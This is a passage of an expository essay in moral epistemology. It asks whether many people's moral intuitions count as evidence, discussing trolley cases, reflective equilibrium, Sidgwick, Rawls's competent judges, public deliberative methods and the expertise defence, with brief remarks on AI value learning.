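# Do Many People's Moral Intuitions Count as Evidence in Ethics and in Learning Human Values?

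## What moral intuitions are and how they are used to test theories

Suppose researchers describe an act to 100 people, and 80 say it is wrong. Has a moral theory that permits the act lost support? This question belongs to moral epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how anyone can know, or reasonably believe, that something is right or wrong. It also matters to people who build AI systems, because they too collect moral judgements and must decide what to infer from them.

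Philosophers often test a general theory on a particular case. To test the theory that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, they might describe a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up one healthy man for his organs. Most people who hear the story judge that the surgeon must not do it, and their judgement seems to count against the theory. In the classic papers, such judgements came from the author and whoever the author happened to ask. Since the 1990s, experimental philosophers have put the same cases to samples of the public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, surveys can check claims about what "we" would judge, though some philosophers deny that ethicists treat intuitions as evidence at all.

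### What an intuition is

A moral intuition is a judgement or impression that something is right, wrong, good or bad, which the person has not consciously inferred from other beliefs. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, gives the example of judging immediately, without consulting any other belief, that torturing a cat would be wrong. Intuitions can also form slowly. McMahan thinks a complicated moral case can require long study before a person reaches a verdict, just as a complicated painting may. According to Huemer (2005), in *Moral Knowledge*, the belief that the United States should not have invaded Iraq in 2003 is not an intuition, even for people who feel sure of it, because it depends on further beliefs about casualties and weapons.

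Philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state an intuition is. McMahan takes it to be a judgement, while Huemer takes it to be a seeming, a state in which something appears true to a person who thinks about it. Something can seem true to a person who doesn't believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, one of two equal lines still looks longer to someone who has just measured both. Timothy Williamson and Edouard Machery think an intuition is not a special mental state, only ordinary competence applied to an invented example. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* cites Machery's comparison from the theory of knowledge, in which a reader who judges that a character in a philosopher's story lacks knowledge uses the same capacity as a listener who notices that a karaoke singer does not know the words.

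Psychologists use the term differently. Jonathan Haidt defines a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", with a feeling of like or dislike and no awareness of any reasoning. Kauppinen (2012), in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*, points out that this definition identifies intuitions by the process that produces them, whereas philosophers mostly identify them by their role as starting points that need no further proof. So a laboratory finding about gut reactions may not apply to a judgment that somebody reached after ten minutes' thought.

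Survey answers also do not always express intuitions. A respondent may tick "wrong" because the act strikes her as wrong, because her church forbids it, or because she guesses that the researcher expects it. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* warns that not every moral judgement rests on an intuition, and lists marks, such as spontaneity and stability, that researchers might use to identify those that do.

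### Switch, Footbridge and Loop

The best-known test cases descend from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The doctrine says that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that she may not aim at as an end or a means. Foot compared two stories. In one, a judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between a track where five men are working and a track where one man is. In both, one person would die instead of five, yet Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled at the framing. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) then replaced the driver with a passer-by and produced the versions that philosophers now use.

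In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where there is one workman who cannot get off either. If she does, the trolley will kill him instead of the five.

In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge over the line, next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. There is no side track, and only a heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it. If she shoves the man over, the trolley will kill him and stop, and the five will live.

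Loop is Switch with some extra track. The side track now curves round and rejoins the main line, so a trolley sent down it would hit the five from the other direction if the one man on the side track were not heavy enough to stop it. The collision kills him. (If the trolley goes straight on, the bodies of the five will stop it before it reaches him.) Turning the trolley kills one and saves five, as in Switch, but here the five survive only because the trolley hits the man.

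Thomson judged that the bystander may turn the trolley in Switch and Loop but may not push the man in Footbridge. Kauppinen reports that most philosophers agree with her about Switch and Footbridge, as do most members of the public in many studies.

A judgement of this kind counts against a principle when the principle, together with the facts of the case, implies the opposite. For example, the principle that one should always act so that the fewest people die implies that the bystander in Footbridge should push. Anyone who judges that she may not push must give up either the principle or that judgement.

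Thomson used Switch against a subtler principle, which she drew from Foot's work, that killing one person is worse than letting five die. The principle explains why the surgeon may not cut up the healthy man. But it also implies that the bystander must not throw the switch, since throwing it would kill one person and leaving it alone would only let five die. Thomson thought the bystander may throw it, so she rejected the principle.

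Loop is a problem for the idea that the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses a person as a means. Under Thomson's test for this idea, an agent uses the one man only if she could not have saved the five had he vanished just before she acted. The surgeon needs the man, as does anyone who pushes the man in Footbridge. The bystander in Switch does not, since an empty side track would serve her just as well. In Loop, the bystander does need the man there, but Thomson still thought that she may turn the trolley. If Thomson is right, the difference between permissible and impermissible rescues cannot simply be that the impermissible ones use somebody. Kauppinen uses Loop in the same way against the doctrine of double effect, but treats the verdict as a good reason to reject the doctrine rather than proof that it is false, because even competent judges make mistakes.

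Thomson's verdicts came from different sources. On Footbridge, she reported that everybody she had asked gave the same answer. On Switch, she relied on "my own feeling". On Loop, she admitted that some people feel more discomfort than they do about Switch, but she overruled that discomfort on the ground that an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference. Her verdict on Loop therefore rests on an argument and is not a pure intuition even by the loosest definition. In another variant, the bystander can work the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the one man. Thomson did not find it obvious that the bystander may go ahead, but other people told her that it was clear, and she guessed that they were right.

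### Why philosophers stipulate the facts

In a real emergency, people are unsure what will happen. Foot remarked that the man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on while the tram went past. In a stipulated case, the description fixes all such facts, so only the moral question remains open. Huemer mentions people who resist the surgeon case by asking what would follow if the healthy patient were the future mother of Josef Stalin. He replies that she is not, because the example stipulates normal conditions. Two people who still disagree about the surgeon therefore cannot be disagreeing about history or medicine.

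Stipulation also gives philosophers something like experimental control. Kauppinen argues that to find out which feature of an act makes a moral difference, one has to compare cases that differ in only one respect. In all the trolley cases, nobody planned the threat, the agent did not create it, everyone on the tracks has an equal claim not to be harmed, and the rails make the process seem free of chance. The cases differ in how the one man dies.

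The control is imperfect, and much of the later literature is an attempt to improve it. Footbridge differs from Switch in at least two ways: the man's death becomes a means of saving the five, and the bystander physically pushes him. Either could explain a difference in verdict. Kauppinen mentions a variant called Trapdoor that removes the physical contact, because the bystander drops the man onto the track by working a switch some distance away. Loop keeps the bystander's action the same as in Switch and changes only the causal role of the man's body. These comparisons depend on readers accepting the stipulations, since a reader who cannot believe that one body would stop a trolley is judging a different case.

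### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers seldom reject a principle because it conflicts with a single intuition. Most follow some version of what John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, which McMahan describes in steps. The thinker begins with her intuitions about cases and discards those with an obviously distorting source, such as self-interest. She keeps her considered judgements, which she made while informed, calm and impartial, and which stay stable over time. She then looks for principles that both imply and explain these judgements. The principles she tries first never fit all of them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she may amend the principle, but if it explains a great deal and amending it would lose that explanatory power, she may give up the judgement instead. She keeps adjusting principles and judgements until they all cohere.

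Thomson later rejected one of the most widely shared verdicts in the subject, which she had done most to make famous, because of her judgement about a similar case. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection that shares its title with her paper, records that Thomson came to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley in Switch. A chapter summary from Oxford University Press gives the argument. Suppose the bystander could also turn the trolley onto herself. That would be admirable, but morality does not require it of her. If she turns the trolley onto the workman instead, she makes him die for her good deed, which Thomson thought unacceptable. Turning it onto him then seems no more acceptable when she cannot turn it onto herself.

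Philosophers disagree about why coherence should make a belief more credible. On one view, a moral belief is justified entirely by its fit with the thinker's other moral beliefs. McMahan prefers the view that deep principles justify moral beliefs and that intuitions are signs of those principles, roughly as observations guide a scientist towards a law. Neither view settles whose judgements the thinker should start with. She could use only her own or add those of the 80 people in the survey.

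### When an answer is evidence

Evidence for a claim is anything whose presence makes the claim more probable than it was before. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. Let W be the claim that the act is wrong, and let E be the survey result, that at least 80 of 100 people call it wrong. Then

likelihood ratio = P(E if W is true) ÷ P(E if W is false).

The result supports W if the ratio is above 1, counts against W if it is below 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. One updates by multiplying the odds on W by the ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a majority this large would turn up 60% of the time if the act were wrong and 30% of the time if it were not. The ratio is then 2, so someone who began with even odds on W should move to two to one, and the probability that the act is permissible drops from a half to a third. If a theory implies that the act is permissible, the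 theory's probability drops in the same proportion, say from 30% to 20%, provided that the survey bears on the theory only through this act.

The size of the majority does not determine the ratio. If people recoil from any act that draws blood, then 80 votes out of 100 against such an act are about as likely whether it is right or wrong, and the ratio is close to 1. Fifty-five votes from more discerning people could be stronger evidence. Nobody has an independent list of right answers to score respondents against, so any figure for the ratio depends on a view about how moral judgement works.

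It also depends on what moral claims are about. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, states it in terms of moral facts that don't depend on the attitudes of any actual or hypothetical beings. For a realist, the people in the survey are like witnesses, and all 100 could be wrong.

On an attitude-dependent view, moral or evaluative claims are true because of the attitudes of some person or group. People's answers about a case may then reveal part of what makes such a claim true, though people can misreport their attitudes or misunderstand the case.

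Value learning means inferring what people value from what they say, judge or do, usually so that an AI system can act on those values. It requires an error model, which is an assumption about how people's judgements depart from their values. Someone doing value learning may want to know only what the 100 people care about and leave open whether they are right to.

Huemer would give the opening question a qualified yes because, other things being equal, an intuition that nearly everyone shares is less likely to be an error than one that many people reject. Other philosophers would count only competent or trained judges, so they would first want to know who the 80 people were. W. D. Ross, whom Bedke quotes, wrote that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics". Defenders of a first-personal method hold that each thinker must work from her own judgements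 and reasons, whatever the 80 people reported. Peter Singer, as McMahan recounts, suggested that it might be best to forget our particular moral judgements altogether, which would make the survey irrelevant. Those who think that values depend on attitudes will want to know whose attitudes the survey measured and whether those people's attitudes count.

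## The view that the public's intuitions are evidence of what is right

### The parity argument

Someone who rejects a theory because pushing the man in Footbridge seems wrong to her is treating her own intuition as evidence. It seems to follow, as Huemer (2008) says in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, that anyone who treats her own moral intuitions as evidence of what is right should presumably give everyone else's the same standing, unless she has special evidence that their minds are defective or that hers is exceptional. This report calls that the parity argument.

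This view assumes that an intuition is evidence because of how well it tracks what is right, regardless of whose intuition it is. Suppose that wrong acts strike a woman as wrong 80% of the time, and permissible acts strike her as wrong 40% of the time. Her intuition that an act is wrong then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If her neighbour judges just as well, his intuition has the same ratio, and she would need a reason to use one and ignore the other. How much his intuition adds to hers depends on whether they formed their views independently. She knows her own intuition more directly than his. He may have misread the story in a survey or ticked a box without thinking, so she can reasonably discount his answer a little, but not completely.

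The argument won't persuade anyone who gives intuitions no weight. It is a problem for philosophers who use their own intuitions as evidence against theories but ignore the public's. They would have to show that the public are worse judges, or that moral inquiry is not a matter of collecting evidence from other people.

Parity also seems to favour common-sense morality. W. D. Ross thought that the main moral convictions of "the plain man" were "knowledge from the start", which philosophy did not need to prove. If everyone's intuitions count, reflective equilibrium might change common moral beliefs only as far as consistency requires. Huemer describes this reasoning but rejects it, because he thinks that widespread biases give believers in intuition good reason to abandon many common beliefs. His objection does not refute parity, because a bias that nearly everyone has presumably affects the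 philosopher too, and so gives her no reason to prefer her own intuitions to other people's.

### Sidgwick's test of agreement

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought that disagreement with other people could by itself make a moral belief uncertain. He set four conditions that a seemingly self-evident proposition must meet to have the highest certainty anyone can reach. Its terms must be clear and precise, its self-evidence must survive careful reflection, it must be consistent with whatever else the thinker accepts as self-evident, and there must be no unresolved disagreement about it with other people.

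His demand for reflection shows how little he trusted first impressions. He observed that most people can see at a glance what is polite, as clearly as they see what is right, even though custom is the final authority on politeness. A rule may therefore seem obvious only because people have long been familiar with it. He suspected that parts of his own moral code were conventional in the same way.

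Sidgwick's argument for the test of agreement starts from the idea that truth is the same for all minds, so if two people's judgements conflict, at least one of them is mistaken. A thinker who has "no more reason to suspect error in the other mind" than in her own must, at least for a time, become neutral between the two. Sidgwick admitted that she may not feel neutral and may instead alternate between affirming her view and doubting it, but that is still far from certainty.

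Disagreement weakens a belief more than agreement supports it. A proposition is not self-evident to someone who accepts it only because everybody else does, since she has not seen for herself that it is true. Sidgwick still allowed that general consent is practically the only evidence most people have for their most important beliefs. He noted that even scientists accept most of science because they believe other experts have checked it and do not materially disagree.

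Sidgwick used "Common Sense of mankind" to mean the common sense of those people whose moral judgement his reader was prepared to rely on, not the opinions of everyone. Common sense also did badly in the tests. Almost everyone accepts its rules while they are vague, but that agreement ends when someone tries to make them precise. Everybody agrees, for example, that people should keep their promises, but people disagree about whether a promise still binds after the person who received it has died, or when keeping it would now harm that person. Sidgwick found the same pattern in one common-sense duty after another.

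Critics complain that he applied the test less strictly to his own principle, that each person should regard anyone else's good as much as her own. Egoists deny this principle, and most people think they may put their families first. He could reply that the test allows an exception when there is more reason to suspect that the other side is mistaken, and that family affection is the sort of thing that distorts judgement. That may be right, but Huemer's parity argument contains almost the same exception, and anyone who is quick to suspect error in others can use it to discount many people's intuitions.

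### Theories that need to fit only what almost everyone accepts

In *Ethical Theories and Controversial Intuitions*, Cosker-Rowland (2023) proposes a standard for judging theories of why acts are right or wrong, such as utilitarianism. Under this standard, a theory gains support from fitting intuitions shared by almost everyone who at least understands the issue, but not from fitting controversial ones. The proposal concerns the shared project of building such theories, so it leaves open whether an individual can be justified in a controversial moral belief.

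The case for this view rests partly on an analogy with science. If one laboratory observes something and others repeat the experiment without observing it, the observation supports a theory that predicted it only if someone can explain why the others failed. Similarly, if a philosopher's theory fits only her own intuitions, they support it only if she can explain why other people's intuitions differ.

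There are reasons not to settle for a simple majority. Most Americans think that the death penalty is morally acceptable and that cloning animals is wrong, but ethicists do not try to build theories around either view. Cosker-Rowland also gave 105 online respondents two stories about trivial, harmless disobedience that nobody would discover. In response, 71% said it was wrong to ignore a boss's rule about wearing a tie or doing up a button, and 55% said it was wrong to ignore a parent's arbitrary curfew. Majority opinion can also change quickly, as it has in America on same-sex marriage, and it would be odd if the merits of a moral theory changed with it.

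"Almost all" people share an intuition, in the sense used here, if everyone shares it, or if a substantial majority does and there is good reason to think that the dissenters are mistaken, for example because they lack moral concepts. A split of 99 to 1, unlike one of 60 to 40, is itself some reason to suspect that the one dissenter has misunderstood.

This standard would rule out many intuitions used in current debates. In samples of 467 and 114 people, around 40% thought it permissible for the bystander in Footbridge to push, so Footbridge could no longer count against a theory. The standard would also rule out several of the cases on which Ross relied. He thought a world in which the virtuous are happy and the vicious unhappy is better than one with the same amount of happiness but the reverse distribution. In a survey of 196 people, 46% did not share his intuition about a similar case.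 He also thought it wrong to break a promise in order to produce 1,001 units of good rather than 1,000, but 23% of a group of 77 disagreed about a similar choice between two charities. Cosker-Rowland described a murderer who has reformed and whose imprisonment would deter nobody. Of the 196 respondents, 61% did not think the judge should punish him when close monitoring was an alternative.

These are small online samples, and the exact percentages matter less than the fact that dissent is common. A more serious worry is that the claims nearly everyone accepts do little to help us choose between moral theories. In the same survey, between 97% and 99% agreed that it is sometimes wrong to kill, that we should sometimes help people and that we should sometimes keep our agreements, but hardly any theory denies these claims. Sidgwick likewise found that agreement is easiest to get for vague statements.

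Some of the intuitions that survive are less bland. In an earlier survey, over 90% judged against spending one's life attached to a machine that supplies pleasant experiences, which is a problem for the view that only pleasure matters. Widely shared intuitions can also conflict with one another. Peter Singer argues that people who accept a duty to save a child drowning in a nearby pond cannot consistently deny a duty to give much of their income to people dying far away. If he is right, even a demanding theory might satisfy the standard, because its rivals would also contradict something that almost everyone believes.

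The standard is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence comes in degrees. If 60% of respondents judge that the bystander may not push, and that result is even slightly more likely if pushing is wrong than if it is permissible, then it is weak evidence that pushing is wrong, and a theorist who sets it aside loses information.

### Public versions of reflective equilibrium

A judgement that people disagree about need not be excluded if the method can give it less weight. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Baderin (2017) argues for giving contested judgements less weight, as part of a wider comparison of individual and public forms of the method. She sorts these forms by who supplies the principles, who supplies the judgements about cases, and who revises them when they conflict.

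In the usual, individual form, one philosopher does all three. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the method after Rawls, describes it as a search for coherence among one person's beliefs. He opposed starting only from widely shared judgements, because that would require consensus too early and exclude too many possibilities. Philosophers can compare their results afterwards, but Baderin points out that when the results differ, they will want to trace the difference to particular judgements and reconsider them, and at that point they are no longer working alone.

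Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit went furthest in the other direction. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed people who had lived with disadvantage and professionals who worked with them, aiming to revise their theory in light of what they heard. The interviewees could contribute both principles and judgements, and at times Wolff and de-Shalit describe them as partners in the reasoning. The interviews led Wolff and de-Shalit to add being able to communicate in the local language to their provisional list of the things a person needs to be able to do to live well.

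Baderin doubts that anyone could carry out the full version of this method. Wolff and de-Shalit mostly fitted what people told them into categories they already had, and she thinks they had little choice. The public's views are seldom organised into moral principles, and people's general and particular views often conflict. In one study, people rejected the principle that someone deserves extra rewards for talents they have by luck. But when the same researchers described particular people who did better only because of natural talent, respondents tended to say that the more talented deserved more. It is unclear how a philosopher and the public could jointly decide which of these views to give up.

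Her own proposal is more modest. The philosopher supplies the principles and does the revising, and the public supply judgements about cases. (David Miller, a political philosopher, by contrast looks to the public for principles of justice and gives less weight to their reactions to particular cases.) She prefers the public's judgements because a judgement cannot support a principle it came from. A philosopher who has spent years defending a view of promising knows what each new case about promises would mean for that view, and this may affect how they judge the case. In the sciences, researchers often ask people who do not know the aim of an experiment to classify the observations. Lay respondents can do the same job for thought experiments.

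Where people disagree, Baderin would start from the majority's judgement and give it less weight the closer the split. As in any reflective equilibrium, the philosopher may still overrule that judgement, but a philosopher who always overrules it may not really be using reflective equilibrium.

Lay respondents haven't absorbed philosophical theory, but they have absorbed other doctrines from religion, law and custom. They may apply these to a case without noticing, much as people apply the rules of etiquette. The public's judgements are therefore more independent of the theories being tested, as the analogy with science requires, but not necessarily more accurate. Baderin suggests looking for signs of distortion in the data. For instance, if answers vary with social class, self-interest may be influencing them.

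Another difficulty is that reflective equilibrium calls for considered judgements, and a survey may collect only first reactions. Some defenders of public methods would therefore have people deliberate before giving their judgements. Suppose a survey finds that people think it is better to prevent one death than any number of mild headaches. An ethicist may discard this intuition because it has awkward implications, but the respondents had no chance to consider that objection. They might have given up the intuition, or they might have had a good answer. In a moderated discussion group or citizens' panel, they can hear the objection and decide for themselves.

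On this approach, a view gains credibility from having survived objections. Experience of the situation also adds credibility, since people who have cared for a sick relative have probably already thought about what illness does to a family. A view's popularity does not show that anyone has examined it, since people can hold a belief unreflectively because no one around them questions it. The drawback is that far fewer people take part, since a panel may have 20 members where an online survey has millions of respondents. Deliberation may also create the problem that Baderin wanted to avoid, since people who have spent a day discussing principles are no longer so unfamiliar with them.

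Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, combine surveys with deliberation to make policy. Their example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers first screen the answers for the influence of wording, order and passing moods. Policymakers, ethicists and other experts, with some input from citizens, then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. This comparison supports the preference for saving more lives, which utilitarians endorse, as would people choosing a rule without knowing whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. The preference for saving women over men fares badly because no major theory supports it.

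Public judgements help to choose between policies and, where theories conflict, may affect how much weight each theory gets, but they do not change the theories themselves. Singapore now has a national research programme named after the method. According to a notice that Bauer (2026) posted, the programme covers artificial intelligence as well as pandemics, precision medicine and healthy ageing.

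| Version | Who supplies principles | Who supplies judgements about cases | Who revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual (Daniels) | The philosopher | The philosopher | The philosopher |
| Strongly public (Wolff and de-Shalit) | The philosopher and the public | The philosopher and the public | The philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| Public principles (Miller) | The public | The philosopher | The philosopher |
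| Public judgements (Baderin) | The philosopher | The public | The philosopher |
| Deliberation first | Mainly philosophers | Members of the public, after discussion | Participants revise their own judgements, then philosophers look for coherence |
| Collective, for policy (Savulescu and colleagues) | Mainly established ethical theories | The public, after screening | Policymakers and experts, with some citizens; the theories stay fixed |

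### Can an opinion poll settle a moral question?

Not long ago, a poll would have found that large majorities believed women should be subordinate to men. The bioethicist John Harris called it "outrageous in the extreme" to let sampled preferences decide whom a self-driving car condemns to death. More generally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, morality is supposed to guide what people do and think as well as describe it. A theory is not false merely because people often fail to live or judge by it.

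Defenders of public intuitions can accept all this, because they claim only that the intuitions are evidence. A claim can have evidence in its favour and still be improbable. Suppose again that 80 of 100 people call an act wrong, and that this result has a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone with strong independent grounds for thinking the act permissible might start with odds of one to nine that it is wrong. After the survey, her odds should be two to nine. Her confidence that the act is permissible should fall from 90% to about 82%, so she should still think it is probably permissible.

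Savulescu and colleagues add that an intuition can lose all its support when someone traces it to prejudice. They also ask critics what they would use instead of the public's intuitions. Ethical theories conflict, they argue, and most or all of them rest partly on the intuitions of a small number of philosophers, whose backgrounds may be unusual. Ignoring everyone else's intuitions would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few".

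Some of the trouble with polls comes from the form of the question. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare referendums with the collective method, using the example of whether people's responsibility for their own health should affect how a society shares out healthcare. A vote yields a coarse answer, while surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries can show under what conditions people would say yes, and why. But Tsiakiri and colleagues are mainly interested in whether a policy is politically legitimate, and consulting the public could make it legitimate even if the public's intuitions were no guide to moral truth.

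The reply that evidence is not proof defeats the claim that polls are irrelevant, but it doesn't establish how much weight they deserve. A poll that mostly records a prejudice deserves very little. Screening can help with some distortions. Researchers can detect the influence of wording by changing the words, without making any moral assumptions. But to discard a preference for saving members of one's own ethnic group, they must already judge that ethnicity is morally irrelevant. Most people who would do the screening today accept that. In a society where nearly everyone believed the opposite, the screeners would probably have believed it too, and would have kept that preference in the data.

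## The view that only competent or trained judges count

Instead of discarding bad survey answers after collecting them, researchers could decide beforehand whose judgements to collect. Ross called the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people the data of ethics, comparing them to the sense-perceptions on which natural science relies. Bedke explains that Ross gave moral convictions this role because he thought ethics cannot appeal to sense experience. It seems sensible to prefer the convictions of people who think carefully, just as a scientist prefers readings from a good instrument. But education can instil prejudices as well as remove them, so anyone who follows Ross needs a way of recognising good judges that doesn't simply pick out the people who agree with him.

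### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) sought a reasonable method for deciding between people's conflicting interests. He modelled it on the study of inductive logic, in which logicians look at how competent investigators judge the strength of evidence for a conclusion and try to state the principles those investigators follow. Rawls proposed to treat the verdicts of competent moral judges in the same way.

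The procedure starts by selecting the judges. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and knows the facts of the case. The definition doesn't require her to have studied philosophy. She follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind, and tries to allow for her own biases. She also has "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests in conflict, either from having had such interests herself or from imagining what they mean to the people who have them. She considers each interest as carefully as she would her own.

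Rawls did not count a judge's moral opinions towards her competence. He wanted to argue that some principles are reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply them, and this would be circular if he had defined competent judges as people who accept those principles. He also refused to define competence by race or class, and thought that doing so was a mark of ideology.

Competent people still judge badly when they are frightened or ill-informed, so only their considered judgements count. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from her verdict, must have looked carefully into the facts, and must feel certain. Everyone concerned must have had a chance to put their side. Competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases in the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest cannot decide, none of their verdicts counts.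 The judge must not have reached her verdict by deliberately applying an ethical principle, because the verdict could not then test that principle. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an easy one of a kind that comes up in ordinary life.

Rawls's original ban on hypothetical cases excludes every trolley case. His rules could therefore admit a shopkeeper's verdict on a real dispute between neighbours but not a professor's verdict on the trolley case Loop. Rini notes in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that Rawls dropped the ban in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though he still set aside judgements that people make with hesitation or little confidence.

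Once the judgements are in, the next task is to find principles that fit them, which Rawls called explication. Write J(c) for the competent judges' considered judgement on a case c, and P(c) for the verdict that a competent person would reach by applying a set of principles P intelligently and consistently. Then P explicates the judgements if

P(c) = J(c) for every case c under review.

The judges need not have had P in mind, and P need not describe what caused their verdicts. Fewer principles are better, other things being equal, and having a separate principle for each case gains nothing. An explication fails if it gives the wrong verdict, or none, on any case it is supposed to cover.

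A successful explication is a reason to accept the principles, but Rawls added three tests. Competent judges should tend to accept the principles after free discussion. The principles should help with difficult questions, such as the justification of punishment, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. And where a principle conflicts with some considered judgements, people should feel on reflection that the judgements were mistaken. For example, competent people often blame others for characteristics they could not have changed by choice. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule that such characteristics do not merit blame, they frequently decide that their judgement was wrong.

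Much of this procedure is a third-person inquiry. A researcher could choose the judges by their traits, record their verdicts and look for principles that fit, without consulting her own moral views. Rawls called explication "an empirical inquiry". He expected individual quirks to cancel out over many judges and cases, making the results more trustworthy than principles "a man might fashion out of his own head". But the procedure is only partly empirical, because the last test appeals to "our intuitive conviction" that a judgement is at fault rather than the principle. Rawls also offered principles without collecting anyone's verdicts. He argued for them on the grounds that they condemn the Inquisition, which had no good evidence that heretics endangered other people's salvation, and that they yield the accepted rule about freedom of thought.

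Rawls's way of choosing judges isn't fully neutral. Someone who thinks that the interests of the well-born deserve more care than other people's would fail the test of competence because of that moral view, so it would be unsurprising if principles of equal treatment fitted the verdicts of those who passed. Rawls replied, in effect, that we want reasonable and impartial people to decide cases in which our own interests are at stake. That is a good reason to choose them as arbitrators, but it doesn't show that they know what is right. Alican (2017) makes a related complaint in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, that the outcome was more doctrinaire than such a method should have allowed.

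R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism. O'Neil defends him in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, arguing that Rawls's method relies on a consensus among competent judges, and that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. Rawls had much the same view of objectivity. A moral realist will want more than such a procedure, because competent judges could all agree and still be wrong.

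### The expertise defence

Rawls asked for competence but not for training. When experiments suggested that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's intuitions, some philosophers replied that the intuitions of trained philosophers may be more reliable, an argument known as the expertise defence. Timothy Williamson, whom Kauppinen quotes, presumes that professional philosophers have "substantially higher levels of skill in thought experimentation than laypeople do". He compares them with physicists, whom nobody expects to stop work to investigate their own competence just because untrained undergraduates are bad at laboratory experiments.

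Rini points out in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that the analogy mainly concerns the burden of proof. Williamson needs only the claim that, in an established discipline, evidence about novices is a poor guide to the professionals. He doesn't have to identify a particular skill that philosophers acquire.

In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and colleagues (2010) considered three forms that philosophers' skill might take: better concepts for sorting cases, mastery of theories that guide their intuitions, or more practical know-how with hypothetical cases. After reviewing the psychology of expertise, they found no good reason to think that any of these protects philosophers from the mistakes other people make.

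Even if ethicists are better judges, lay people's intuitions can still count as evidence. Suppose an ethicist is 8 times as likely to judge an act wrong when it is wrong as when it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 8), and a lay respondent's ratio is 2. Three lay respondents who independently judge the act wrong then provide as much evidence as one ethicist who does, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. To justify ignoring the public altogether, one would have to show that lay respondents' ratio is close to 1, or that their answers add nothing once the ethicists' answers are known.

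### The feedback objection

The main objection to the expertise defence is that people need direct feedback on their mistakes to become experts, and ethicists don't get it. According to research summarised in Bach's *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, experts consistently outperform novices at judging livestock, playing chess and forecasting the weather. They struggle to do so in clinical psychiatry, stockbroking and long-term political forecasting, where they get too little of this feedback. Bach quotes an example from the philosopher Steve Clarke, in which a nurse has an intuition that a patient is about to have a heart attack. The nurse soon finds out whether she was right, so over the years she can learn which of her intuitions to trust, but an ethicist who judges that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop never finds out.

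Jesper Ryberg, whose arguments Rini examines, thinks ethics differs in kind from mathematics and chess. A mathematician can check a hunch by finding a proof, and a chess player can check one by seeing who wins. Ethicists often accept or reject a theory because of their intuitions, so they have nothing independent to check those intuitions against. Ryberg also proposes a test for whether experts' intuitions come from special experience. A novice looking at a difficult proof or chess position has at best a vague idea of what to think, but people with no philosophical training often have strong and immediate intuitions about difficult moral cases. Ethicists' intuitions therefore don't seem to come from experience that other people lack.

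Rini answers that ordinary people also have immediate opinions about physics, illness and the law, yet there are experts in all three. Rini adds that philosophers using reflective equilibrium do have independent checks, because they can test one intuition against other intuitions and principles, much as we test one perception against others. This answers Ryberg's novice test well. It answers the problem of feedback less well, because doctors can also see whether their patients recover, though Rini replies that such observations may themselves depend on medical theory. Law is a closer parallel, but a higher court can settle what the law requires, and ethics has no such court. A philosopher who makes her intuitions consistent with one another may still be mistaken.

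Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, rejects Ryberg's premise, arguing that philosophers do receive sufficient feedback about the quality of their intuitions and that their experience plausibly affects those intuitions. Bach argues that theories themselves provide feedback, because a philosopher can see from her armchair whether a theory is simple and unifies many phenomena. These features may indicate that she is making progress. But Bach is defending philosophers' skill in building theories, and deliberately leaves their intuitions aside.

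Whether feedback improves a philosopher's intuitions depends on where it comes from. Feedback from colleagues trains her to judge as they do, which makes her more accurate only if they are mostly right. This objection undermines ethicists' claim to special authority and puts them closer to equal footing with the public. It doesn't show that the public judge better, since they have no known correct answers to check their intuitions against either.

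### Skill in context

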